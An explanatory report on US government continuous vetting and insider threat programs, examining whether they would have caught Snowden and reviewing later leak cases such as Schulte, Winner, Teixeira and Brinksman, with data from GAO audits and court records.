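Continuous vetting should reveal many problems years earlier. A security officer can now learn of an arrest within days, rather than at the next reinvestigation, if the police enter it in a database that the software searches. Agencies told GAO that timely information was the main benefit of the reform. But the council's quarterly metrics do not measure how much sooner problems emerge or how many people lose a clearance because of an alert.

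Early warning helps only if someone acts on it. ODNI asks agencies to report the average time they take to decide what an alert means and, when it suggests an imminent threat, to remove the person's access. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) tested 13 of these averages from seven agencies and found 12 wrong or missing. DCSA could not report how long it took to remove access because its systems did not record it.

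That is a serious gap, because the time it takes to remove access is the most important figure in an emergency. If an agency learns of a threat but takes a month to close the person's accounts, it has gained little from daily checks.

ODNI officials told the auditors that they used the data to assess progress only on timeliness. This mainly means how fast agencies process clearances, so an agency could meet every target even if it detected no spies. In July 2026, GAO's acting head wrote to ODNI that the office still had not fixed the problems with the reliability of its data (GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026)).

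The best available evidence on effectiveness is a survey of opinions. GAO asked 45 agencies in 2024 whether the reforms had improved their ability to manage risk, and 51 per cent thought they had, at least somewhat. Among contractors, an estimated 22 per cent agreed and 45 per cent saw no change. However, the question was about taking on new staff, while continuous vetting is mainly meant to check people who already have access.

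Delays in building a new computer system have also held the program back. The Pentagon began building the National Background Investigation Services in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but now aims to complete development in fiscal 2027. It had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the older ones by 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. People in national security jobs will not move to the most advanced version of the checks until fiscal 2028 at the earliest.

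These findings don't mean that continuous vetting fails, since it turns up tens of thousands of unreported arrests and debts every quarter. But eight years after SEAD 6, the government can't show how much harm the program has prevented.

### Would it have flagged Snowden?

It would probably have produced an alert in 2009, but not in 2012, when he began copying files.

The NSA looked Snowden up on March 31, 2009, in Scattered Castles, the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share. It found nothing against him and approved his access a week later. An entry about him appeared about three weeks after that check, and the NSA missed it. The details of the entry are redacted, but it was serious enough that in September 2010 the CIA refused to give him access for a new job with Dell, which had to find him work that needed no clearance.

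For a time, one intelligence agency turned Snowden away while the file another relied on showed no problems. Continuous evaluation is well suited to catching this kind of failure because software can recheck records every day at little cost. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the database's alerts for such entries now work. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known.

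Snowden's reinvestigation in 2011 was a second chance to find the problem, but nobody spoke to his CIA supervisors. A review led by Frank Montoya, then the government's senior counterintelligence official, found the reinvestigation inadequate (Government Executive's *Snowden’s Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013)). The investigators also did not independently verify his report of a past security violation. The only character references they spoke to were the two he had supplied, his mother and his girlfriend.

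The Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Mishandled NSA Leaker's Background Check* quotes *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that none of the individual errors suggested the investigators had missed a red flag. A proper investigation might still have limited Snowden's career, because his CIA supervisor had recorded six counseling sessions about his conduct between October 2007 and April 2008 and would presumably have mentioned them if anyone had called.

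A travel check might also have caught Snowden's trip to India. According to SBS's *What was Edward Snowden doing in India?*, he took a course there on how to break into computers and did not tell investigators about the trip when he renewed his clearance the following year. The omission would have justified some questions, but it is much less likely that he would have lost his clearance over it.

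By the summer of 2012, continuous evaluation software would have found little on Snowden. The published parts of the House Intelligence Committee's review describe him coming in late, quarreling with a manager and staying up playing video games. None of that appears in a police or credit database. He also took two polygraph examinations before moving to Hawaii. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

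Snowden's opinion of his employer changed, and no database records that kind of change. A colleague from an earlier post remembered him saying that government surveillance had gone too far. Another, in Hawaii, remembered him defending Chelsea Manning. Both spoke up only after the leak. Such views are lawful and fairly common among technical staff, so an agency that treated them as grounds for removal would lose many honest people, and the rest would learn to hide their views.

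The old reinvestigations had investigators talk to people who knew the employee and might have mentioned a grievance, although USIS did this badly in Snowden's case. Under continuous vetting, those conversations are more likely to depend on an alert. The new system is much better at finding an arrest like Alexis's, but it may be worse at finding someone with a clean record and a grievance.

### Five true alerts among 40,000

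Rare events are hard to predict even with good tests. The figures in the following example are invented, except for the population, which is close to the size of DCSA's program.

Suppose the government checks 4 million people, 10 of whom will leak secrets, and the checks produce alerts for half of the future leakers and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | People | Share who trigger an alert | Alerts |
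|---|---|---|---|
| Future leakers | 10 | 50 per cent | 5 |
| Everyone else | 3,999,990 | 1 per cent | About 40,000 |

Only one alert in about 8,000 concerns a leaker. A person who triggers an alert is about 50 times more likely to leak than the average employee, but the average employee's chance of leaking is only 1 in 400,000.

At two hours each, 40,000 alerts would take about 80,000 hours to review, a year's work for some 45 people. Identifying future leakers would be harder than reading the alerts, because a future leaker's unpaid debt looks like anyone else's. If reviewers couldn't tell the difference and revoked the clearances of 2 per cent of the people they reviewed, about 800 people would lose their clearances, and there would be only a one in ten chance that any of the five leakers was among them.

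The false alarm rate in the example is plausible. If DCSA's 3.9 million people produce 1.13 new alerts per hundred people each quarter, that is about 44,000 alerts a quarter. Most of those alerts are based on a real arrest or debt and are false only as predictions of a leak.

Continuous vetting is therefore better suited to managing ordinary risks, such as debts that could expose someone to bribery, than to finding the next Snowden. Agencies can also use it more intensively on small groups. Among 1,000 system administrators, a 1 per cent false alarm rate produces about ten alerts. The odds that any one alert concerns a leaker are no better than in a larger workforce, unless administrators leak more often than other people, but ten is few enough that an agency could interview everyone flagged and their colleagues.

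### Privacy, errors and social media

People who apply for a clearance agree to let the government examine their lives. The objection to continuous vetting is that the examination never stops, and that it covers millions of people who will never do anything wrong. It can also expose information about other people, since a credit file or police report may name a spouse.

Under SEAD 6, agencies may run the checks only on people who hold a clearance or a sensitive position. They may not keep information about anyone else unless it bears on the case of the person being checked, with some exceptions, such as evidence of a crime. ODNI stated in a privacy notice in the Federal Register (2018) that its system keeps the records it retrieves only long enough to deliver them to the person's agency. *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021) repeats this. The limit applies only to ODNI's system,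 and the agency that receives the records keeps them under its own rules.

Those files are themselves a target. In 2015 intruders breached the personnel office's systems and exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of cleared staff with debts to choose whom to bribe, so a program meant to reduce insider risk can increase it if the government guards the results badly.

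SEAD 6 allows checks of any information "lawfully available to security officials", which is broad enough to include public social media posts. SEAD 5, a separate 2016 directive, lets investigators read such posts but bars them from asking for passwords. Snowden's history suggests that investigators would gain little from reading them. In 2006 he wrote on a public forum that he had no high school diploma, but in 2012 he gave the NSA a résumé indicating that he had graduated from high school. If investigators had known the account was his, they could have spotted the conflict. That would have raised doubts about his honesty without revealing any plan to leak.

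Records can also be wrong, or belong to someone with the same name. SEAD 6 requires agencies to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm that a damaging record concerns the right person, and bars them from acting against anyone solely on unverified information. The systems that track the vetting also produce errors. In January 2026, a software update at DCSA wrongly marked people as no longer enrolled, and the agency had to correct the records.

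The safeguards apply to formal decisions, but an alert can harm an employee before anyone makes one. Contractors complained at the September 2026 meeting that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract or program, and that DCSA has published no timetable for resolving alerts. DCSA replied that it was collecting better data and that some people were hard to reach, often because they had changed jobs. Contractors suggested first contacting the employer's security officer, who usually has a current phone number. Until DCSA resolves the alert, the employee still has a valid clearance but may not be able to use it for the new job, and he has no formal decision to appeal.

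## What does the government-wide insider threat program require?

The US government's insider threat program requires every agency that handles classified information to have an office that combines personnel and security records, such as those from continuous evaluation, with network monitoring and reports from colleagues. This lets the office see both an unpaid debt and a large download, for example, which may each look harmless to officials who see only one of them.

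President Obama ordered the program on October 7, 2011, almost six months before Snowden moved to Hawaii. The White House said at the time that the order reflected proposals from a committee formed after Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks. Snowden's leaks later sped the program up.

### The deadline Snowden beat

Executive Order 13587 covers every agency that operates or uses classified networks, and every user of those networks, including contractors like Snowden. The order appears with the later policy in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

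The order created an interagency Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards. Obama issued the standards on November 21, 2012, about six weeks late. Agencies then had 180 days to set up their programs, which put the deadline at about May 20, 2013, the day after Snowden flew to Hong Kong.

Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* reported that the government had withheld the details of the standards. Officials released the text only after someone had obtained it independently, according to beSpacific's *National Insider Threat Policy*.

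The order also made the NSA partly responsible for other agencies' security. It named the secretary of defense and the NSA's director jointly as the "executive agent" for protecting classified networks. They had to develop technical standards and assess whether agencies followed them. The NSA had this duty throughout the months when Snowden was copying its files.

### What every agency must have

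There are 26 minimum standards by the count in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), and they fall into six areas:

- A senior official manages the program and reports on it to the head of the agency every year.
- A central office gathers information about possible threats, looks into them, and documents what it did about each one.
- The people in that office train in counterintelligence, privacy law and the rules for referring cases to investigators.
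- Other departments give the office access to their records.
- The agency can monitor what users do on all of its classified networks.
- Everyone with a clearance takes awareness training within 30 days of starting, and again every year.

The central office is the most important of these. In many organizations the security department knows about an employee's foreign travel, the personnel department knows about his reprimands, and the network staff know what he downloads. The standards entitle the insider threat office to all of this information, including payroll and disciplinary files, polygraph reports, print logs and records of removable media.

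Such an office might have noticed Snowden sooner. An analyst who knew about his reprimand, his bulk downloading and his full network drive would have had better grounds for an inquiry than someone who knew only one of these, although Snowden's duties would still have given him a plausible explanation.

The standards required agencies to be able to monitor users but did not specify what the tools had to record. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's classified and military computers, specified this in February 2014 in Directive 504. Agencies must be able to log keystrokes, capture screens, read the contents of emails and chats, and follow a file after someone renames or moves it. They must also be able to link each record to a specific person. An agency must have all these capabilities but may wait to use the more intrusive ones until something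 triggers them.

People with clearances must sign an agreement that their agency may monitor them on unclassified networks too and may use the results against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Agencies must also limit access to the monitoring data and consult their lawyers and privacy officials about how the program runs.

### From an unusual download to a decision

Agencies organize the work differently, but an invented example can show how the parts fit together. Suppose an analyst named Ellen usually opens about 40 documents a day on a classified network, then downloads 3,000 one evening.

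1. Monitoring software compares the download with Ellen's normal activity and alerts the insider threat office.
2. Someone in the office opens a case and reviews what she did that evening. She searched for one program by name and saved the results to her own network folder. She printed nothing and used no removable media.
3. The office requests her other records. She has no unexplained debts or unreported travel, but her personnel file describes a dispute with a manager on the same program.
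4. After consulting the agency's lawyers, the office asks her supervisor whether her work required the documents. He says it did not.
5. The office decides where to send the case. Signs that secrets had reached a foreign power would require a referral to the FBI. Here there are none, so the case goes to the agency's own security office.
6. Security officers interview Ellen. She says the program is breaking the law, and that she was collecting evidence for the inspector general.

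If she is telling the truth, the agency should not interfere with her complaint. The executive order says the program "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But the office has already detected her disclosure, and her supervisor knows about the investigation. She might also face questions about whether she was entitled to collect so many documents.

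Combining records made Ellen look more suspicious in step 3 because a quarrel with a manager can be a motive for theft, but it can equally result from an employee objecting to wrongdoing. The program is good at bringing such facts together, but it depends on someone interpreting them fairly.

### What the leaks added

The White House responded to Snowden's disclosures with a memo to the heads of the main national security agencies, *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (2014). Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, signed it on February 11. Several of its measures correspond to weaknesses that Snowden had exploited.

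| Measure | Deadline in 2014 | What Snowden had been able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find especially sensitive documents on shared sites and restrict them to people who need them | September 30 | Read most of the files with an ordinary clearance |
| Separate system administration from removable media transfers | September 30 | Run servers and also take data off them |
| Require a second person to approve copying to removable media | December 31 | Fill memory cards alone |
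| Store logs of privileged users where those users can't reach them | December 31 | Work where the logging probably did not reach |

The memo thus required the rest of the government to follow a two-person rule for transfers, as the NSA already did. It allowed exceptions for approved internal processes such as encrypted backups, and for cases where a second person was impractical, provided the agency reduced the risk in another way.

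The officials in charge already knew about the problem of removable media. The memo lists it first among the priorities that the program's steering committee had set in 2012, the year Snowden began copying. Monaco's main contribution was therefore to add deadlines and detail. Agencies had to comply within their existing resources.

Agencies also had until the end of 2014 to stop anyone from being alone in particularly sensitive places. The NSA had still not fully done this in its machine rooms by 2016.

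The steering committee had concluded that technology alone could not stop a determined insider. The memo therefore also directed officials to add security and insider threat duties to the performance plans of all intelligence employees, starting in fiscal 2015.

### Slow progress

By January 2015, about twenty months after the deadline, the six parts of the Defense Department that GAO examined had begun to meet the minimum standards, according to GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015). GAO chose the six for their roles and history, so the results don't represent the whole department. The public version of the report does not name them.

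Only three of the six had worked out what normal activity on their networks looked like. The minimum standards did not explicitly require this, but GAO considered it a key element of a good program. Without such a baseline, monitoring software could easily overlook a download like Ellen's.

The department had also failed to do an analysis of gaps in its program that was required by law. Its officials believed that existing assessments were enough, but GAO replied that the department had never documented whether those assessments covered what its program could do. The department also had no office dedicated to overseeing the program, although its own experts had made 59 recommendations about insider threats to its computers as early as 2000. In 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general still wanted more progress, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon watchdog DoD remains vulnerable to insider threats*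 (2017).

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for making and maintaining US nuclear weapons, did worse. It established its program in June 2014, a year late. GAO found that by May 2023 the department had not carried out seven required measures, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from independent reviewers. Defense One (2023) reported that the task force had already identified four of the unmet standards in its March 2022 assessment of the department.

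The department's lack of a single central office was part of the problem. Its senior official for insider threats worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the secretary of energy, analyzed and responded to incidents. The budget included no dedicated money for the contractors who run the nuclear weapons sites, although contractors outnumbered the department's employees by about nine to one. The standards call for annual progress reports, but the latest one GAO reviewed covered 2017.

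The department agreed to GAO's recommendations and has made some progress. By April 2025 it had revised the order that governs its program, which GAO counted among the priority recommendations the department had carried out.

The National Insider Threat Task Force says an agency has reached "full operating capability" when it meets all the standards. In November 2018 the task force published the *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework*, a set of optional further steps. Agencies can choose the steps that suit their work, because the task force thought more uniform standards would be too rigid. An official list of questions about the framework includes one about why the task force was introducing it when many agencies had yet to reach full operation, five and a half years after the deadline.

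The government does not seem to have published a count of the agencies that have reached full operation since then, or an estimate of the leaks the program has prevented. Prevented leaks are hard to count because nobody knows who would have stolen files without the monitoring. But the standards require each office to document every case and its response, so agencies should be able to report how many cases they open, how long those take to resolve, and how many had an innocent explanation. They could also occasionally stage a suspicious download to see whether the office reacts. GAO's reviews mainly tested whether agencies had the required parts of a program, but an agency with all of them could still fail to detect someone stealing files.

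### The task force since 2025

The task force became part of the new National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) in November 2014, according to the center's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*. The NCSC is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), so cuts at ODNI can weaken the task force, the one body that helps agencies build their programs and checks the results.

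Those cuts began in 2025. The center had already gone from five directors to one, and officials expected severe budget cuts to follow, according to Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). They said the administration could not formally close the center without Congress but could still reduce it to a shell.

A version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* would have established a National Counterintelligence Center. The intelligence provisions that became law in December 2025, as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), have no section on such a center, but they do have one on a plan for "optimized staffing" of ODNI.

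Deeper cuts followed in 2026. ODNI's acting director, Bill Pulte, began dismissing staff in June, according to sources cited in ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (2026). *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he announced a 30 per cent staff reduction on July 28. Neither report shows how many of the affected staff worked on insider threats.

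The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) still existed in September 2026 and still listed strengthening "insider risk programs" among its duties, but its main page no longer mentioned the task force. The center's page on the task force, *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, is now in an archive of old government websites. These changes may only reflect a redesign. It's unclear whether the task force still assesses agencies or how many people it has left.

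Each agency runs its own insider threat office, so monitoring can continue without the task force. But outside checking, which the Department of Energy evidently needed, would suffer. Referrals may suffer too, because the FBI has made deep cuts to the squads that hunt spies (Lucas, 2026, *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*).

### Spies, leakers and whistleblowers

The national policy defines insider threats to include espionage, terrorism and unauthorized disclosure. Critics object that this groups someone who gives a document to a reporter with someone who sells it to a foreign government. In June 2013 the news service McClatchy reported that a Pentagon strategy for the program required managers to treat leaking as equivalent to aiding the country's enemies.

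Officials can reply that foreign governments read newspapers, and that the law on classified information makes no general exception for good motives. This is a convincing argument for monitoring for leakers and spies in the same way, because software can't detect what someone intends to do with a download. It is a weaker argument for investigating them in the same way, because a spy may still be working for a foreign service that wants more, while a leaker may have acted once over a specific grievance. The standards allow for different investigations by permitting referrals to several offices.

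Critics also complain that the program turns colleagues into informers. Its training teaches people with clearances to recognize "indicators of insider threat behavior" and says they have a duty to report it. Such training could have led the colleague who noticed Snowden's full network drive to report it. But if employees learn to report opinions or awkward behavior, they will produce many false leads and stop talking frankly to one another. An agency can limit the damage by teaching staff to report specific acts, such as asking for a password, and by not rewarding them for how many reports they make.

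The most serious objection concerns people like Ellen. A whistleblower who has classified evidence must keep it on classified systems, which the agency monitors. Inspectors general run hotlines that accept confidential complaints, but an insider threat office may still see the employee collecting documents or drafting the complaint. The executive order limits what the program may try to do, but it cannot keep a monitoring tool from recording lawful acts like these.

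In March 2014 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies notified Congress that the CIA, during routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers, had picked up emails about whistleblower complaints involving congressional staff. Senator Charles Grassley made the notices public in 2018, after years of asking for their declassification. In July 2014 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told senators that monitoring staff who came across a protected disclosure were not meant to report it to the agency's leaders. That policy is reasonable, but employees can't check whether the staff follow it.

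The main protection against retaliation is Presidential Policy Directive 19, which Obama signed on October 10, 2012, six weeks before he issued the insider threat standards. It bars officials from punishing intelligence employees for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels, whether by demoting them or revoking their clearances. An employee who suspects retaliation can ask the agency's inspector general to review the case, then appeal to a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies. The directive does not protect disclosures to the press. It also did not clearly cover contractors, so Snowden could not have relied on it. Congress extended protection to intelligence contractors in January 2018.

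The public evidence on whether these protections work is limited but discouraging. In 2018 The Daily Beast described an unpublished government review of 190 retaliation complaints at six agencies. The agencies had decided only one in the employee's favor. Some of the other complaints surely lacked merit, and the figure doesn't show how many, but such a low success rate gives employees little reason to trust the system.

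Older cases had already damaged that trust. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped former colleagues complain to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002 about a wasteful surveillance program. He later spoke to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the following year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for not using official channels. Drake is an imperfect example because he was charged after he spoke to the reporter, but his case probably influenced more people than any training course on hotlines.

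Better protection for whistleblowers would help the insider threat program, because an employee who trusts the inspector general is less likely to take files to a journalist. Congress is considering modest changes in a bill described in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would give inspectors general seven days to provide security guidance to a whistleblower who wants to contact the intelligence committees. Without that guidance, an employee can wait indefinitely for a lawful way to deliver a classified complaint. The bill would also require intelligence agencies to notify the committees when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution, which would help Congress see whether any of those people had first tried to complain.

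## Did the reforms prevent later leaks?

Insiders have continued to take secrets from US agencies, including the NSA, since June 2013. The two largest known thefts are weaker evidence against the reforms than their size suggests, because Harold Martin had been hoarding files since the 1990s and Joshua Schulte stole from a CIA network without user activity monitoring. Later thefts were much smaller, and the insiders usually took the material out on paper. When any of it became public, investigators mostly found the source within months.

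The table lists eleven cases. The entries for Aurelio Perez-Lugones and Ian Brinksman describe what prosecutors allege.

| Person | Agency and role | When | How the material left | What exposed the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin | NSA and others, contractor | 1990s to August 2016 | Paper and digital files taken home | Odd messages to a security company |
| Nghia Pho | NSA, software developer | 2010 to March 2015 | Paper and digital files taken home | Reportedly, a tip from Israel |
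| Joshua Schulte | CIA, developer and temporary administrator | April 2016 | Bulk copy of backups | Publication by WikiLeaks |
| Reality Winner | NSA, contract linguist | May 2017 | One printed report | A news outlet's inquiry, then print records |
| Abraham Lemma | State Department and others, IT administrator | 2021 to August 2023 | Documents, notes and photographs | A security review |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard, IT support | 2022 to 2023 | Retyped text and photographs | Documents spreading online |
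| Jareh Dalke | NSA, systems security designer | Summer 2022 | Printed pages | An undercover FBI agent |
| Asif Rahman | CIA, analyst | 2024 | Printed pages | Documents posted online |
| Nathan Laatsch | Defense Intelligence Agency, IT specialist | Spring 2025 | Handwritten notes | His own email to a foreign government |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones | Contractor, system administrator | October 2025 to January 2026 | Printed pages and notes | Probably newspaper articles and print records |
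| Ian Brinksman | CIA contractor, systems developer | 2026 | Notes read out by phone | Online articles and access records |

Nine of the eleven had technical jobs, but only three were clearly administrators. Schulte's theft depended on his administrator rights, and prosecutors have said Lemma's did too. Most of the others seem to have used the ordinary reading access that came with their clearance and job. Controls aimed only at administrators would therefore have missed most of the eleven.

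### Thefts that began before the reforms

Martin worked for at least seven companies as a government contractor between December 1993 and August 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Gets 9 Years for Retaining Defense Data*. One was Booz Allen Hamilton, Snowden's last employer. Over two decades he collected up to 50 terabytes of classified documents, CyberScoop reported. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019) lists the end date of his offense as August 27, 2016, the day the FBI arrested him.

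Much of that hoard must predate Secure the Net, but Martin's indictment lists NSA documents dated 2014, so he was still taking files after the agency had announced its two-person rule and begun tightening its monitoring. Neither measure seems to have exposed him. Politico reported in 2019 that the Russian security company Kaspersky had alerted the NSA after its researchers received cryptic Twitter messages, which investigators traced to Martin.

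Pho was an NSA employee who wrote software for the agency's hacking unit. He received 66 months in prison for removing what the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* calls "massive troves" of classified material. His plea covers 2010 to March 2015, so he kept removing material for 21 months after the first Snowden stories. He had Kaspersky's antivirus software on his home computer. Press reports in 2017 said Israel had broken into Kaspersky's network, found NSA hacking tools there, and warned the agency.

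These two cases count against the reforms, though less than the 50 terabytes would suggest, because the controls introduced in 2013 could not recover what Martin had already taken home. But both men kept carrying material past the guards while the NSA was reporting initiatives as complete, and the only known warnings came from outside the agency.

### The CIA network that nobody was watching

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force investigated, and its findings became public in 2020 after prosecutors used them as evidence in Schulte's trial. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes how he obtained them.

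The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range was so wide because the CIA had kept no adequate record of what people did on the network. Users shared administrator passwords, removable media had no effective controls, and anyone on the network could read old data indefinitely.

The national insider threat standards of 2012 already called for user monitoring on networks like this one, yet the task force wrote that the network had met every CIA requirement. The CIA had apparently never turned the national standard into a rule for its "mission systems", the computers that its operational units ran themselves, though it had secured its main office network much earlier. The task force admitted that the CIA had moved too slowly on safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches at other agencies.

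In 2016, the House Intelligence Committee cited a related weakness at the CIA. The CIA's inspector general had reported that the agency still did not require a second login step, such as a physical token, even for privileged users.

Schulte's case also involved a control that worked at first and then failed. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the sequence:

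1. In March 2016 managers moved Schulte to another branch after a dispute with a colleague, and he lost his rights over a project.
2. In April he used his administrator powers to give himself those rights back.
3. The CIA noticed, warned him, and ordered the transfer of administrator privileges from the developers to another division.
4. Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it stayed open.
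5. On April 20, after his colleagues had left, he used that session to restore his privileges and copy the backups. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

Computers often check a user's rights only when a session starts, so removing an account from the list of administrators does not affect sessions already running. Whoever revokes the rights also has to end the open sessions. Logs stored where Schulte could not access them, as the 2014 White House memo required, would have preserved the evidence.

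Nobody noticed the theft for ten and a half months, until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign government, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The network held a folder called Gold, with the finished versions of the tools, which the CIA protected better than the rest. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, partly because WikiLeaks kept publishing older versions that were harder to use. The thief seems to have taken less protected files from the network but missed Gold. Protection may not have been the only reason, because Gold was also several terabytes in size, which made it harder to export.

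### Warnings that nobody acted on

Teixeira, an IT support specialist at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod, began opening hundreds of classified documents in January 2022, according to KSL's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*. He shared them with other users of Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* puts the total at hundreds of pages, many of them top secret.

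The Air Force inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four instances of "questionable activity", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. Memos that prosecutors filed in court show that supervisors told Teixeira in September 2022 to stop taking notes on classified intelligence, and in October to stop his "deep dives" into it. They caught him reading intelligence unrelated to his job again in January 2023, but he kept his access throughout this period.

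*Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) lists some people's intentional failure to report what they knew among the main causes of the leak. In partial defense of Teixeira's supervisors, the inspector general found no evidence that they knew he was giving the documents to anyone (Stars and Stripes, 2023). They knew only that he kept reading things he had no reason to read. But the insider threat program exists to catch that behavior, and an office that had received all four reports would easily have recognized it. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people for dereliction of duty (CBS News, *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*).

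The inspector general also found that night-shift staff were sometimes alone for hours and that nobody monitored print jobs. The deadline for agencies to stop leaving people alone in particularly sensitive places had passed eight years earlier.

Teixeira's arrest seems to have exposed a second leaker. The State Department said in 2023 that while reviewing its security after the Discord leaks, it had found signs that Lemma was removing classified information. Lemma had been conspiring with Ethiopian officials since 2021. He sent them dozens of documents, notes and photographs, some classified TS/SCI, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). He pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026, and has agreed to a sentence of between 10 and almost 22 years.

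Lemma's case is the strongest evidence that the reforms did not solve the problem of system administrators. He did what Snowden had done, on a much smaller scale but for more than two years rather than about nine months, when a decade of new rules was already in place. A 60-day review found him, so the evidence had probably been in the department's records all along without anyone looking for it.

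### From an article to a name

Reality Winner printed a single NSA report on May 9, 2017, carried it out under her clothes, and mailed it to The Intercept. The outlet showed a copy to the government on May 30 to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet from her desk computer. The FBI arrested her on June 3, 25 days after she printed the report.

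The new controls did not stop Reality Winner from printing and removing the classified report she leaked in 2017, which she did not need for her work as a linguist. But the NSA could now identify everyone who had printed a particular document, and within days it had identified everyone who had printed this one.

The method narrows the list of suspects further with each document a leaker releases. Suppose 10,000 people can use a database and each report in it has 300 readers. One leaked report leaves 300 suspects. If people chose what to read independently, only about nine of them would have opened a second leaked report, and probably nobody but the leaker would have opened a third. Colleagues read many of the same reports, so investigators need more than three leaked reports to identify the leaker, but the list still shrinks quickly.

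The FBI used this approach against Brinksman, a systems developer for a CIA contractor. *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) summarizes the affidavit. Five articles in the journalist Aida Chavez's newsletter drew on five classified CIA reports. Investigators listed who had opened the reports and who had visited the newsletter. Six people had visited it, but allegedly only Brinksman had viewed all five reports and all five articles. The FBI says he would read a report, leave the secure room, fetch his phone from his car and call Chavez with his notes. Call records showed more than 800 calls or attempted calls between them in 2026.

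The calls may mean less than they appear to, since prosecutors describe the two as a couple. The first article appeared on March 11, and the FBI arrested Brinksman on October 23 after a referral from the CIA. The matching therefore took more than seven months. Gosztola (2026) reports in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* that a judge has since released him on bail over the government's objections.

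Perez-Lugones, a system administrator for a contractor in Maryland, allegedly tried to hide what he was printing. Johnson (2026) gives the FBI's account in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*. On October 28, 2025, Perez-Lugones took screenshots of a top secret report, pasted them into a Word file with the default name "Document1", and printed it. A log of file names would have shown nothing of interest, but his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages. He had cropped one screenshot badly, so one of four bullet points was illegible, and three days later The Washington Post quoted the other three.

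The FBI was following him by December 12, a little over six weeks after that first printout. It arrested him on January 8, 2026, and says it found a classified report in a lunch box in his car. The Post published two more articles based on his material between the start of the surveillance and the day after his arrest. Investigators had been watching for a meeting with the reporter, which may explain why they waited to arrest him. He had passed online courses on handling classified information and on unauthorized disclosure in September 2025, the month before he allegedly began.

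Other cases have moved at different speeds. The documents Rahman leaked appeared on social media in October 2024 (MCAC's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*), and the FBI arrested him the following month. Daniel Hale, a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave a reporter documents about drone warfare, 11 of them marked secret or top secret. The FBI searched his home in 2014, but prosecutors did not charge him until May 2019, according to RCFP's *Former intelligence contractor, charged under Espionage Act, changes plea to guilty*.

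All of this depends on the leaked material becoming public. A foreign intelligence service doesn't publish what it receives, so investigators have no list of documents to start from.

Access records also do not stop staff from opening intelligence reports unrelated to their jobs. Snowden had been able to do this, and the 2014 memo was meant to prevent it. Prosecutors say that Brinksman "reached far outside his own duties" and that Perez-Lugones had only administrative work. Both could apparently still open such reports.

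### Socks and notepads

Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it secrets because he objected to the Trump administration. He attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but left enough visible for the FBI to identify him (ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

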